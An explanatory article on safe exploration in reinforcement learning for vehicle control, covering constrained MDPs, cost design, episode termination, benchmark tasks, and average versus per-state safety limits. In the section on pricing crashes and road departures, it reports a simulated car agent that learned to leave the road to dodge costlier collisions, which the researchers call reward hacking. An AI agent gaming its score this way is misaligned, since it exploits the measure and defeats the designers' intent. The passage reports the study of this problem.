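# Safe exploration and constraint violations in reinforcement learning for vehicle control

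## What a safe driving agent learns and what counts as a violation

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. In vehicle control, the actions are steering, throttle and braking, and the score usually measures progress along a road or towards a destination. Some trials end in collisions. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such failures rare while the agent is learning. A constraint violation is a breach of a safety rule that the designers set in advance, for example that the car must not touch an obstacle or leave the road. Evaluators must report both how well the agent drives and how often it breaks the rule. The measured frequency of violations depends on how the designers turn the rule into a number and on whether they count violations during or after training.

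### A car, a yard and a goal

A simulated car must cross an enclosed yard and reach a marked goal without hitting any obstacles. The state is a complete description of this world at one instant, including the position, speed and direction of travel of the car and every other object. The agent normally has only an observation, which is whatever the car's sensors pick up, so an obstacle hidden behind another one is part of the state but doesn't appear in the observation. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave their simulated car 240 distance readings to nearby vehicles and obstacles, along with its own speed, heading and steering angle and the relative position of the checkpoints ahead. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) used only one forward-facing camera, the speed and the steering angle. They describe their work as the first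 demonstration of deep reinforcement learning on a real car.

At every step the agent chooses an action, which consists of a steering angle and an amount of throttle or brake. The simulator computes what happens next and returns a new observation and a reward, which is a single number. For the car in the yard, the reward might be the distance gained towards the goal since the previous step, with a bonus on arrival. An episode is one attempt, from the starting position until the car arrives or runs out of time. The policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action. In current work it is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights. OpenAI's *Part 1*, an online introduction to the field, describes the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected return, where return is the total reward over an episode.

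An untrained network has random weights, so the car's first manoeuvres are random too, and the agent can't learn from the reward that driving into a wall is bad until it has done so. Later crashes happen because designers deliberately make the agent sometimes depart from the best action it has found so far, so that it can discover better ones, such as a faster line through a gap. Kendall and colleagues did this by adding random noise to the steering and speed commands. The noise drifted from step to step but kept returning towards its average. They had to tune it with the safety driver in mind, because mild noise with a strong pull back to the average was easier for the driver to anticipate, while stronger noise took the car into a wider range of situations to learn from.

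Crashes may also continue throughout training. Many standard algorithms learn only from fresh experience, then discard it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that such methods must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### Why the cost stays apart from the reward

Subtracting a penalty from the reward for each collision is the obvious way to discourage collisions, but it works only if the penalty is large enough. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a post by the same three researchers announcing a set of simulated test environments of that name, illustrates the problem with a car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. In an example with invented figures, each trip pays 10. A careful policy completes four trips an hour without a collision and earns 40, while a reckless policy completes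 six trips and collides five times. With a fine of 2, the reckless policy earns 50, more than the careful one. With a fine of 5, it earns only 35. The two policies earn the same at a fine of 4, but nobody can calculate this break-even fine before training because it depends on what the policies turn out to be capable of.

Ray and colleagues argue more generally that a designer cannot reliably calculate in advance which penalty will produce a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing. In the yard, for example, the car could avoid every penalty by never moving. Even if a fixed penalty eventually produces a careful policy, it does nothing to limit crashes during training. Ray and colleagues cite three earlier experimental papers in which these problems appeared.

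Their alternative is to have the simulator emit a cost at each step, separate from the reward, such as 1 if the car is touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The reward then describes only the task. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm raises or lowers λ, the penalty per unit of cost, until the agent meets that rate. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) shows that when λ is fixed, the constrained problem becomes an ordinary one with the reward r − λc, where r is the original reward and c is the cost. The agent is still trained with a penalty, but the algorithm sets its size instead of the designer.

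Two further arguments support the separation. First, safety rules tend to have a point at which they are satisfied, and lowering the cost further brings no useful gain, whereas more speed or more completed trips are usually still worth having. Second, a cost for striking a person stays valid whether the car is delivering parcels or parking, so designers may be able to reuse it across tasks. Ray and colleagues offer the second argument as a conjecture and did not test it.

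They also address the criticism that someone still has to write the cost function, and that writing it badly only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour into the cost function. They reply that techniques for learning rewards from human data can also be used to learn costs. That may help a developer, but it does not fix a published result whose cost function left something out. For example, if the function covers obstacles but not the boundary wall, a car that scrapes along the wall for the whole episode has a cost of zero.

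Gu, Yang and colleagues list several other definitions of safety in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Under one, an agent is safe if it never enters a state humans have labelled unsafe. Under another, it is safe if it can always return to any state it has visited, so that every mistake is reversible. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general criterion because it rules out good irreversible actions as well as bad ones.

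### The constrained problem written out

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Kushwaha and colleagues trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. Write r_t and c_t for the reward and cost at step t, T for the last step of the episode, π for the policy and τ for an episode that the policy produces. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\right] \le d$$

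The goal is to find the policy with the highest average total reward among all policies whose average total cost per episode is at most d. A person chooses d, which is called the cost limit.

The symbol E stands for an average over all the episodes that could happen under this policy. *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) describes three sources of randomness in these episodes. The simulator draws the starting state at random, which in the yard means the layout of the obstacles and the position of the car. The outcome of an action can also vary, for instance because another vehicle may or may not brake. The policy itself may be random, assigning a probability to each steering angle and drawing one. The average reward and the average cost are taken over the same episodes.

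Both averages describe a single trained policy, not repeated training runs. Training again with a different seed (the random number that fixes a training run) will produce another policy with another expected cost. The expected cost also depends on the starting states included in the average, so a more densely packed yard can raise it above d without any change to the policy. Evaluators can't compute these averages exactly in a driving simulator, so they estimate them from as many episodes as they can run.

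Ray and colleagues add up the costs of an episode without discounting, as does Gronauer. Kushwaha and colleagues use a discount factor γ, which multiplies the cost at step t by γ to the power t. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps into the episode counts for about 0.37 of a collision at the start. A limit on discounted cost is therefore not a limit on the number of collisions, and the value of d is hard to interpret without knowing which sum it applies to.

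In the Safety Gym experiments, Ray and colleagues set the limit d at 25 for episodes of 1,000 steps, with a cost of 1 for every step that involved an unsafe interaction. A policy that spends 25 steps of every episode in contact with something therefore counts as safe. For a rule such as "no collisions", most people would want a limit close to zero, but Gu and colleagues warn that a limit of zero can ruin performance on the task.

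A "violation" can therefore mean a single step with a positive cost, an episode whose total cost exceeds d, or a policy whose expected cost exceeds d. For example, suppose half of a policy's episodes have a total cost of 0 and the other half have a total cost of 50. If d is 25, the policy satisfies the CMDP even though half its episodes exceed the limit. When a paper reports "no constraint violations", the first thing to check is which definition it uses.

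Researchers can also use stricter constraints. One requires the total cost to stay within the limit with a given probability. Another, called a state-wise constraint, must hold from each state where some policy could meet it. The expected-cost version is still the usual starting point. For example, the safety chapter of the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on CMDPs.

### Safe during training or safe afterwards

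The CMDP describes a property of one policy. Training passes through a long series of policies, most of them worse than the final one, and the CMDP alone gives no way to measure what happens during that process. So calling an agent "safe" may refer to how many violations occurred while it was learning or to how many the finished policy commits. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, allow for either or both when they write of constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Kushwaha and colleagues ask for safety in both phases. The two counts can differ widely. An agent may crash thousands of times in a simulator and then drive without crashing, and a closely supervised agent may never crash in training but drive badly once the supervisor has gone.

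Kendall and colleagues trained a small electric vehicle on a 250-metre stretch of road. When it left its lane and reached a position from which it could not recover, the safety driver took control and the episode ended. The agent's reward was the distance it covered before the takeover, so the experiment had no separate signal for violations. They discarded episodes that ended for reasons unrelated to the driving, typically because another motorist wanted to use the road. An evaluator who counts takeovers as violations needs a similar rule to exclude those unrelated to the agent's driving.

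Li and colleagues also trained on a real vehicle. A human expert could overrule the agent at any time, and the vehicle would then carry out the expert's action. Interventions dominate early in training and become less frequent as the policy approaches the expert's driving. A low collision count in such a run may be due more to the expert's alertness than to the policy, so it should be reported with the number of interventions.

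A crash in a simulator wastes only computing time, so Gronauer judges safety only at the end of training in Bullet-Safety-Gym, a free collection of 16 simulated tasks, and disregards earlier violations. He reasons that developers who train a policy in simulation and then move it to a physical machine need it to be safe there from the start. This is sound for that purpose, but simulated safety is only as reliable as the simulator. Li and colleagues note that policies often get worse on real roads because the lighting, textures, vehicle dynamics and sensor noise differ. Violations during learning also matter again if the agent keeps learning after the move.

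OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard formalism for safe exploration, but stressed that they were not recommending any particular algorithm. They expected training to move from simulators to the real world because people and other complex systems are hard to simulate. That shift has been slow for driving. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that most studies of the mainstream algorithms had still stayed in simulation, although some groups had moved to real vehicles.

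The two benchmarks therefore rank methods differently. In both, a policy that meets the cost limit ranks above one that does not. Between two policies that meet it, Gronauer compares only reward. Ray and colleagues also compare the cost rate, which is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps, and they call one agent better only if it improves on reward or cost rate without doing worse on the other. If two methods end with the same policy but one has half as many crashes during learning, that method ranks higher only under the Safety Gym rule.

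The end of a training curve can't replace a test, because exploration noise is added to the car's actions during training. Kendall and colleagues switched the noise off for their test runs, and Gronauer did the same for his final evaluation. The same weights can produce different violation counts with and without the noise, so a published count is hard to interpret unless the paper says whether the noise was on.

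## Choosing a driving task and turning the safety rule into a cost

Researchers can test a driving agent on several ready-made simulated tasks, which range in difficulty from one car with a speed limit to junctions full of other vehicles. Each task comes with a cost function, but researchers often change both it and the cost limit, so two results from the same simulator may use different safety rules.

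### Six tasks and their settings

*SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared training methods on SpeedLimit, a toy task, and MetaDrive, a simulator that builds roads out of blocks and adds traffic. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) used MetaDrive; the Reach task from Bullet-Safety-Gym, which supplies a car; and FormulaOne, a walled racetrack in the Safety-Gymnasium suite. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) used the Safety Gym car, which Safety-Gymnasium also includes, and SMARTS, a traffic simulator. Several of these cars sense their surroundings by lidar, which measures distances with laser beams.

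| Task | Observation | Actions | Longest episode | Cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym car | Lidar readings | Drive to each of two wheels | 1,000 steps, or 400 longer steps in Li, Kooij and Spaan | Touching hazards or moving obstacles; varies by task | 25 per 1,000 steps, or 10 per 400 |
| FormulaOne | 28 numbers on level 0, 44 on levels 1 and 2 | Steering, throttle | 1,000 steps of 0.04 s | 1 for contact with a barrier or wall; walls are free on level 0 | 25 |
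| Bullet-Safety-Gym car | Own motion, plus 24 laser rays where the task has obstacles | Wheel speed, steering angle | 500 steps | Leaving a zone, speeding, or touching a bomb or obstacle, depending on the task | Run and Circle 25, Reach 10, Gather 0.2 |
| SpeedLimit | Position, speed, heading | Wheel speed, steering | 500 steps | 1 per step above 1.5 m/s | 0.1, discounted |
| MetaDrive | Own state, route, lidar | Steering, acceleration | 1,000 steps | 1 per step in collision or off the road | 0.1, discounted, in Zhang and colleagues; 25 in Tetteh and Fleming |
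| SMARTS | Traffic scene, read by a network designed for motion forecasting | Acceleration, steering rate | 240 steps of 0.25 s | 10 for a collision, leaving the road or route, or driving on the wrong side | 0.01 |

The two settings for the Safety Gym car are similar despite their different step counts and cost limits. Li, Kooij and Spaan made each simulation step 2.5 times as long, so their 400 steps cover the same simulated time as the original 1,000. Their limit of 10 and the original limit of 25 both allow an average cost of 0.025 per step.

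### How much driving each task contains

SpeedLimit mainly tests the learning algorithm. The car earns reward for driving forward along an avenue, which constantly encourages it to speed. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with TD3, a standard algorithm that ignores cost, it was speeding at almost every step. But the car can always obey the limit of 1.5 metres per second, about walking pace, by slowing down, so a method that fails here probably has a basic fault. Success shows only that the method can give up reward to reduce cost, because the avenue contains nothing for the car to foresee or avoid.

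The Bullet-Safety-Gym car has four wheels and a steering angle, so it handles more like a road vehicle. In Run, it drives between two boundaries that it can cross, like painted lines, but crossing them incurs a cost. It must also stay below a speed threshold. Circle rewards it for driving round a circle without leaving a marked zone, and Gather rewards it for collecting apples while avoiding bombs. In Reach, it drives to a series of goals with obstacles in the way.

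In all four tasks, reward conflicts with safety. When Gronauer trained the car without regard to cost, its total cost was 4.8 to 19.4 times the limit. In Reach, though, his four constrained methods ended with at most 4% of the unconstrained car's reward, and ranking methods by reward is not very informative when all of them are so close to zero. Tetteh and Fleming set the cost limit for Reach at 25 instead of 10, so their results are not comparable with his.

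The Safety Gym car is a small robot with two separately driven wheels and a third that turns freely. Its tasks include reaching a goal, pressing the right one of four buttons and pushing an object to a target. Safety Gym draws a new layout for each episode, which, as Ray and colleagues point out, prevents an algorithm from succeeding by memorising a path. These tasks can therefore test whether a policy steers round obstacles in unfamiliar positions, but not whether it keeps to a lane or gives way, since there are no lanes and the moving obstacles in the button task travel in circles.

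FormulaOne looks much more like driving, with a racing car that must pass seven goals in order, but it is a poor test at present. Tetteh and Fleming ran 1,000 test episodes on level 2, which has 200 barriers concentrated near the goals, using policies from 20 training runs. The car never reached the first goal. The average costs of six methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the average distance the car travelled, although two high-cost methods accounted for much of that. A low cost on this level may therefore mean only that the car hardly moved. On level 0, hitting the walls adds no cost and there are no barriers, so every method tested there had a cost of zero, including one that took no account of safety.

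Only MetaDrive and SMARTS put the car on a road with other traffic. MetaDrive can generate many different roads and tests general driving over a whole route. Tetteh and Fleming used three difficulty settings, with 3, 5 and 7 road blocks and traffic densities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.35. Because the harder settings have both longer routes and denser traffic, a higher collision rate on the hardest one can't be attributed to traffic alone. An evaluator who wants to study traffic should change the density and keep the map size fixed.

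SMARTS is better suited to testing particular manoeuvres. Li, Kooij and Spaan chose overtaking on a two-lane highway and unprotected left turns at an intersection and a T-junction, both without traffic lights. The other vehicles react to the car, and their driving styles vary. By default, SMARTS lets the controlled car stop from top speed in 0.1 seconds, which would make many collisions unrealistically easy to avoid. The researchers therefore capped acceleration and braking at 6.5 metres per second squared and allowed a new action only every quarter of a second. Other vehicles still change lanes unrealistically, moving instantly and without signalling, and the researchers attribute the higher number of collisions in the overtaking scenario to this.

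An evaluator needs MetaDrive or SMARTS to support a claim about behaviour in traffic. The other four tasks take fewer resources and test whether an algorithm can control cost at all.

### Binary or graded cost

A binary cost is either 1 or 0. Zhang and colleagues chose it because it transfers between driving tasks without laborious tuning. It is also easy to audit, since anyone can check from a recording whether the car touched the barrier.

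As a training signal, this cost arrives too late. Tetteh and Fleming point out that a car heading for a barrier has a cost of zero until it hits. Many algorithms address this with a cost critic, a network that learns to predict future cost from the current state. After enough crashes, the critic also predicts a high cost for approaching a barrier. When crashes are rare, it has few examples to learn from. Li, Kooij and Spaan found that critics underestimated future cost early in training on the Safety Gym tasks, which led agents to exceed the cost limit. They considered this a bigger obstacle on those tasks than the way the agents explored.

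A graded cost gives earlier warning. For example, it might grow as the time to collision shrinks, which is the time until two vehicles would meet if neither changed course or speed. Li, Kooij and Spaan tried this in SMARTS, along with a "risk field" that assigns a level of danger to the space around each vehicle. Both sped up early learning, but the final policies were worse than those trained with the plain cost of 10 per unsafe event. They suggest this may be because each measure covers certain kinds of danger and so steers the agent away from solutions that the measure wrongly treats as risky. They give no figures for these trials, so the finding is only a reason to test a graded cost before relying on it.

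Tetteh and Fleming looked for early warning in images instead. They used CLIP, a pretrained model that rates how well a picture matches a sentence, to compare simulator frames with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". On FormulaOne, they checked whether the scores rose during the 1 to 40 steps before contact. In all 96 comparisons, the scores tended to be lower before a collision than at other times when the car was touching nothing. They did not run this check on MetaDrive. They kept the CLIP scores out of the cost, which is a practice worth copying. The limit still applied to actual contacts, so the failure of the warning signal could not distort the safety measurement.

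A graded signal may help training, but the reported cost should record events that a reader would recognise as violations. If the rule allows for degrees, as a speed limit does, a binary cost hides how large each violation is. The SpeedLimit car, for example, has the same cost per step at 1.6 metres per second as at 10. The evaluator can make up for this by also recording the car's speed, and the impact speed in a collision.

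A published comparison can also mix the two kinds of cost without making it obvious. Li, Kooij and Spaan point out that the original experiments with CAL, one of the methods they compare, used a robot's actual speed as the cost in a speed-limit task, whereas their own version used 0 or 1. Total costs from the two versions are in different units even though the task has the same name.

### Ending the episode at the first violation

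Researchers disagree about whether a crash should end the episode. In SMARTS, Li, Kooij and Spaan end it when the car collides, leaves the road or drives on the wrong side. They first tried letting it continue, but early in training the car would leave the road and often stay there until time ran out. These useless steps filled the store of past experience from which the algorithm learns, which they report "severely hinders policy learning".

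Zhang and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. One of the methods they tested, Recovery RL, uses a critic that estimates the risk of a future violation as

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{risk}}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\right]$$

Here c_t is the binary cost and γ is the discount factor. At the first violation, c_t becomes 1 and the second term vanishes, so later events don't count, as if the episode had ended. When the researchers did end episodes at the first violation, the agent could not learn to drive well. They let episodes continue but kept the formula because it prevents the estimated risk from exceeding 1.

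Neither group published a side-by-side comparison, so it is hard to say which difference between the experiments matters. Route length is one plausible explanation. An untrained car in MetaDrive that must start again after every mistake may rarely reach the later parts of a 1,000-step episode. The SMARTS scenarios last at most 240 steps and centre on one or two manoeuvres, so ending an episode early loses less, and a car stranded beside a junction produces no more useful experience. Anyone setting up a new task would do well to try both rules in a short training run and check how much of the stored experience comes from a stuck car.

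Whether an episode ends at the first violation also changes what the cost limit means. If it does end there and the cost is binary, the episode's total cost can't exceed 1. A limit of 25 would then have no effect, because even a policy that crashed in every episode would meet it. If the episode continues, the total also depends on how long each violation lasts, and a car wedged against a barrier for 300 steps has a cost of 300 from a single mistake. Total costs measured under the two rules are therefore not comparable.

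Ending the episode when the car crashes also takes away the reward it would have earned later, which adds to the crash penalty. But in a task where most steps have negative reward, such as a time penalty, a car that crashes early avoids further negative reward. Before using early termination, a designer should check that a car that crashes immediately earns less total reward than one that drives slowly and safely to the end.

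An evaluator can use one rule for training and the other for testing. The share of test episodes with at least one violation can be compared across both rules because it doesn't depend on what happens after the first violation.

### The price of a crash and the price of leaving the road

A designer may give collisions a higher cost than leaving the road because they usually do more harm. When Li, Kooij and Spaan did this in SMARTS, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning how to avoid collisions. They call this reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a score is calculated without doing what the designer wanted.

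A car can learn to leave the road to avoid a collision if leaving has the lower expected cost. Suppose a collision has a cost of 10, leaving the road has a cost of 5, and the car is turning left across oncoming traffic. If it attempts the turn, it will collide with probability p, so the expected cost is 10p. Leaving the road has a certain cost of 5, which is lower whenever p is above 0.5, and a half-trained car may well collide in more than half its attempts. Once it has learned to leave the road, it stops practising the turn, so p never comes down. In general, leaving the road has the lower expected cost when p exceeds the cost of leaving divided by the cost of a collision. If the two costs are equal, that ratio is 1, so leaving the road never has the lower expected cost.

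The researchers report that the effect was worst when avoiding a collision took a series of correct actions. Their limits on braking and steering made such cases common, because the car had to start reacting well before impact. A simulated car that can stop instantly needs only one correct action, so the effect may not appear in tasks with unrealistic brakes.

Their solution was to assign a cost of 10 to every kind of unsafe event. This removes the incentive, but it also ignores a real difference in harm. On a real road, running onto an empty verge to avoid a head-on collision is often the right decision, but equal costs don't favor it. The evidence for equal costs is again an informal account of trials, without figures or a list of the cost values tried, so it doesn't rule out a milder ratio.

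The CMDP offers another solution, because Ray and colleagues' definition allows several cost functions, each with its own limit. An evaluator could set separate limits for collisions and for leaving the road, so that the car could not meet one by breaking the other. This requires an algorithm that can handle several constraints at once. Even with a single cost, the results should list each type of event separately, as Li, Kooij and Spaan do for collisions, road departures, rule violations and episodes that ran out of time. Readers can then see whether a fall in collisions came with a rise in road departures.

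### Zero and positive limits

The usual limit of d = 25, with a binary cost and episodes of 1,000 steps, is easier to judge in seconds. On FormulaOne each step lasts 0.04 seconds, so a policy that just meets the limit can spend one second of every 40-second run in contact with a barrier. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle would scrape along 10 metres of barrier per run. In SMARTS, where each step lasts a quarter of a second, 25 steps would take more than six seconds.

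The cost also doesn't depend on how hard the car hits the barrier. A car could hit it head-on and bounce clear within one step, at a cost of 1, and do this 25 times per episode and still pass. A limit of 25 has no physical basis as a standard for collisions. It makes more sense when the cost marks something a real driver could tolerate briefly, such as drifting over a painted line. Measures that build on the limit have the same weakness. Tetteh and Fleming call an episode a catastrophe when its cost exceeds 4d, or 100 steps, so an episode with a single violent crash lasting three steps doesn't count.

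Zhang and colleagues argue that a driving agent should aim for zero cost at every step, because any unacceptable behaviour by an automated car can end in disaster. They criticise the software released with Safety Gym for assuming limits above zero. A limit of zero also prevents good episodes from compensating for bad ones, because costs are never negative and the average over episodes can be zero only if practically every episode has a cost of zero.

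A positive limit is still useful for research, partly because of how training works. Many algorithms adjust the penalty weight λ after each batch of driving. In its basic form, the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\hat{J}_C - d)\bigr)$$

where Ĵ_C is the measured average cost and η is a small step size. If d is zero, cost can never be below the limit, so λ can rise but never fall. One bad stretch early in training then leaves a heavy penalty in place for good, and the car may learn to stay put. With a positive limit, λ can recover.

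A positive limit is also a more informative test of an algorithm. A car that never moves will often pass at d = 0, whereas at d = 25 the experimenter can see whether the algorithm brings the cost close to the limit or ends up far above or below it. Some tasks may also contain collisions that no policy could avoid, which would make a limit of zero impossible to meet. These reasons don't imply that 25 steps of contact would be acceptable in a car.

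In practice, researchers who want zero often set a very small positive number, and its meaning depends on the units. The limit of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues use in most of their methods applies to discounted cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan give a formula for converting a limit per episode into a discounted one:

$$d_\gamma = d\,\frac{1-\gamma^T}{T(1-\gamma)}$$

T is the number of steps in the episode, and the formula spreads the cost evenly over them. For γ = 0.99 and T = 1,000, a discounted limit of 0.1 corresponds to d of about 1, or one violating step per MetaDrive episode. The limit of 25 that Tetteh and Fleming set on the same simulator is therefore about 25 times as lenient, even though 25 is 250 times 0.1.

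The SMARTS limit of 0.01 is easier to convert into a number of collisions. Each collision adds a cost of 10 and ends the episode, so an average cost of 0.01 allows one collision in 1,000 episodes, or two in the 2,000 test episodes that Li, Kooij and Spaan ran for each scenario. No method came near this, and the lowest count of collisions and road departures in any scenario was 14. The researchers had expected the cost to stay above the limit during training and chose the value to make the algorithm reduce cost as far as it could. A limit used this way is a training setting, so the evaluator still has to decide how many collisions would be acceptable.

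## Why meeting the limit on average leaves some states unsafe

Suppose a driving policy has a total cost of 0 from 90% of its starting states and 200 from the remaining 10%. Its mean cost is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 200 = 20, which is under a limit of 25. But if each step in violation adds 1 to the cost and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the car spends a fifth of the episode in violation whenever it starts in one of the remaining 10%. If each starting state is a different driveway, one household in ten has this problem on every trip. The policy still satisfies the CMDP because the constraint applies only to the average over all starting states.

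### Expected cost as an average over starting states

The cost value of a state is the expected total cost when the policy starts there. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021), in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, write the expected cost of a policy as an average of cost values. If μ(s) is the probability that an episode starts in state s, then, leaving out their discount factor,

$$J_C(\pi)=\sum_{s}\mu(s)\,v_C^{\pi}(s), \qquad v_C^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}c_t \,\middle|\, s_0=s\right]$$

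The CMDP requires J_C to be at most d, which limits the sum but not each cost value in it. Because costs are never negative, the constraint guarantees only that a start s has a cost value of at most d/μ(s), and this bound is weaker for rarer starts. With d = 25, starts that make up 2.5% of episodes can each have a cost value of 1,000, meaning a violation at every step, if the other starts have no violations.

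An average limit of 25 restricts how many starts can exceed it by a lot. At most a quarter of starts can have a cost value of 100 or more, since otherwise their contribution alone would push the mean above 25. But the limit barely restricts how many starts exceed it by a little. If 99% of starts have a cost value of 25.2 and the rest have 0, the mean is still below 25.

Better training doesn't remove the problem, because even the best policy under an average constraint can violate the rule on individual drives (*Safe Score Matching*, 2026). PPO-Lagrangian and similar methods adjust one penalty weight, λ, according to the gap between mean cost and the limit. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) observes that two policies with the same mean cost therefore produce the same adjustment, even if their costs are distributed differently.

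Under a limit on average cost, a policy trained with a single λ will accept cost wherever it brings enough reward. Suppose λ has settled at 0.1. From one start, squeezing through a gap earns 30 more reward than going round, at an expected cost of 200, so the penalty is 20 and the car takes the gap. From another start, a similar gap earns only 3 more at an expected cost of 50, so the penalty is 5 and the car goes round. Violations therefore concentrate where safe driving sacrifices the most reward. In principle, this makes the safety of a specific state more predictable than Ma and colleagues suggest when they describe it as almost random. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a uniform penalty tends to leave the policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

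### Limits on the average, on each state and on each step

Researchers use constraints of three strengths. The table shows what each one still allows if the cost is binary and d is 25.

| Limit | Condition | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Average | The mean of the cost values over all starts is at most d | A cost of 200 from one start in ten and 0 from the rest |
| Per state | The cost value is at most d from every feasible start | 25 violating steps in every episode, or 200 in one episode out of eight from the same start |
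| Per step | The cost is 0 at every step | No violations at all |

A starting state is feasible if at least one policy can keep the cost value from that state within the limit. Ma and colleagues apply the per-state limit only to feasible starting states, because no training method could satisfy it from the others.

The per-state limit would reject the driveway policy, but it still allows violations because the cost value is an average over everything that can happen after the start, such as another driver braking or pulling out. With d = 25, a policy would pass even if the car had a one-in-eight chance of scraping something for 200 steps from every driveway.

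It also matters whether the limit applies only at the start or throughout the drive. Suppose another vehicle cuts in on 5% of trips from a certain driveway, and the policy's cost value, or expected future cost, is 200 just after that happens. The cost value at the driveway is only 10. This policy would satisfy the constraint used by Ma and colleagues, which is defined over starting states. It would violate the one in *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which applies at every state the car visits.

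All of these researchers use the term "state-wise", as does the 2026 study of multiplier networks, which requires the rule to hold at every step. Readers have to check the formula to see which constraint a paper uses. Because costs are never negative, the per-state and per-step limits are equivalent when the threshold is zero, but they differ at any other threshold.

A binary cost stays at zero until impact, so constraining only the current step's cost leaves no time to act. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) accordingly distinguishes between satisfying a constraint now and continuing to satisfy it under the policy. Linrui Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the discounted future cost and show how to convert that into a limit on single steps. If the discounted future cost is at most δ, the expected cost k steps ahead is at most δ/γᵏ, because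 that step alone contributes γᵏ times its expected cost to the total.

With a per-state threshold of δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit rules out any violation that is certain to happen within the next 229 steps, because it would add more than 0.1 to the expected discounted cost. The limit still allows a violation with a probability of up to 10% at the current step, or up to 27% 100 steps ahead. A small per-state threshold therefore comes close to a per-step limit when the outcome of each action is predictable, but less close in traffic, where outcomes are harder to predict.

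When costs are graded, safe steps can also offset dangerous ones. With a threshold of 0.2, four steps with costs of 0, 0, 0 and 0.8 meet the limit on average, because their average cost is exactly 0.2. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) instead counts only the amount by which each step exceeds the threshold, so the last step is a violation of 0.6 and the earlier steps do not reduce it.

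The safety theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm selects during training keeps its expected cost within the limit. It does not guarantee that an individual drive will stay within the limit with high probability.

### Why a limit on the worst episodes doesn't identify states

Some researchers limit the cost of the worst episodes instead of the mean cost. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 10% level is the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes. The driveway policy has a CVaR of 200, so it would fail a CVaR limit of 25. But if only 1% of driveways were dangerous, they would make up a tenth of those worst episodes, so the CVaR would be 20 and the policy would pass.

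Ma and colleagues object that percentile constraints still pool episodes from all starting states, so a particular state may remain unsafe. For example, a second policy might have a 10% chance of a cost of 200 from every driveway, and otherwise a cost of 0. Its mean cost of 20 and CVaR of 200 match the original policy's, and a histogram of its episode costs would look identical. Yet its cost value is 20 from every driveway, so it meets a per-state limit of 25, while the original policy far exceeds that limit from one driveway in ten. Distinguishing the two policies requires repeated episodes from the same starting state.

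CVaR is still useful for preventing rare, severe crashes. A developer with that goal should reject both policies, and a CVaR limit rules them out while the per-state limit of 25 does not. The two measures address different risks, so meeting a limit on one does not guarantee meeting a limit on the other.

### The Feasible Actor-Critic experiments

Ma and colleagues provided early experimental evidence in 2021. Their method, Feasible Actor-Critic, learns a separate penalty weight for each state. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, which apply a single penalty weight to two different learning algorithms, and with CPO, which tries to choose policy updates that keep the expected cost within the limit. They used two Safety Gym tasks, Car-Goal and Point-Button, the second of which has a simpler robot instead of the car.

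Each unsafe action had a cost of 1, and the limit was 10% of steps. This limit is lenient because it allows 100 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, four times the usual 25. The researchers trained each method five times, then ran 100 test episodes with the final policies. They called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its own steps were unsafe.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe steps, on average | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
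|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Goal | Feasible Actor-Critic | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |
| Point-Button | Feasible Actor-Critic | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |

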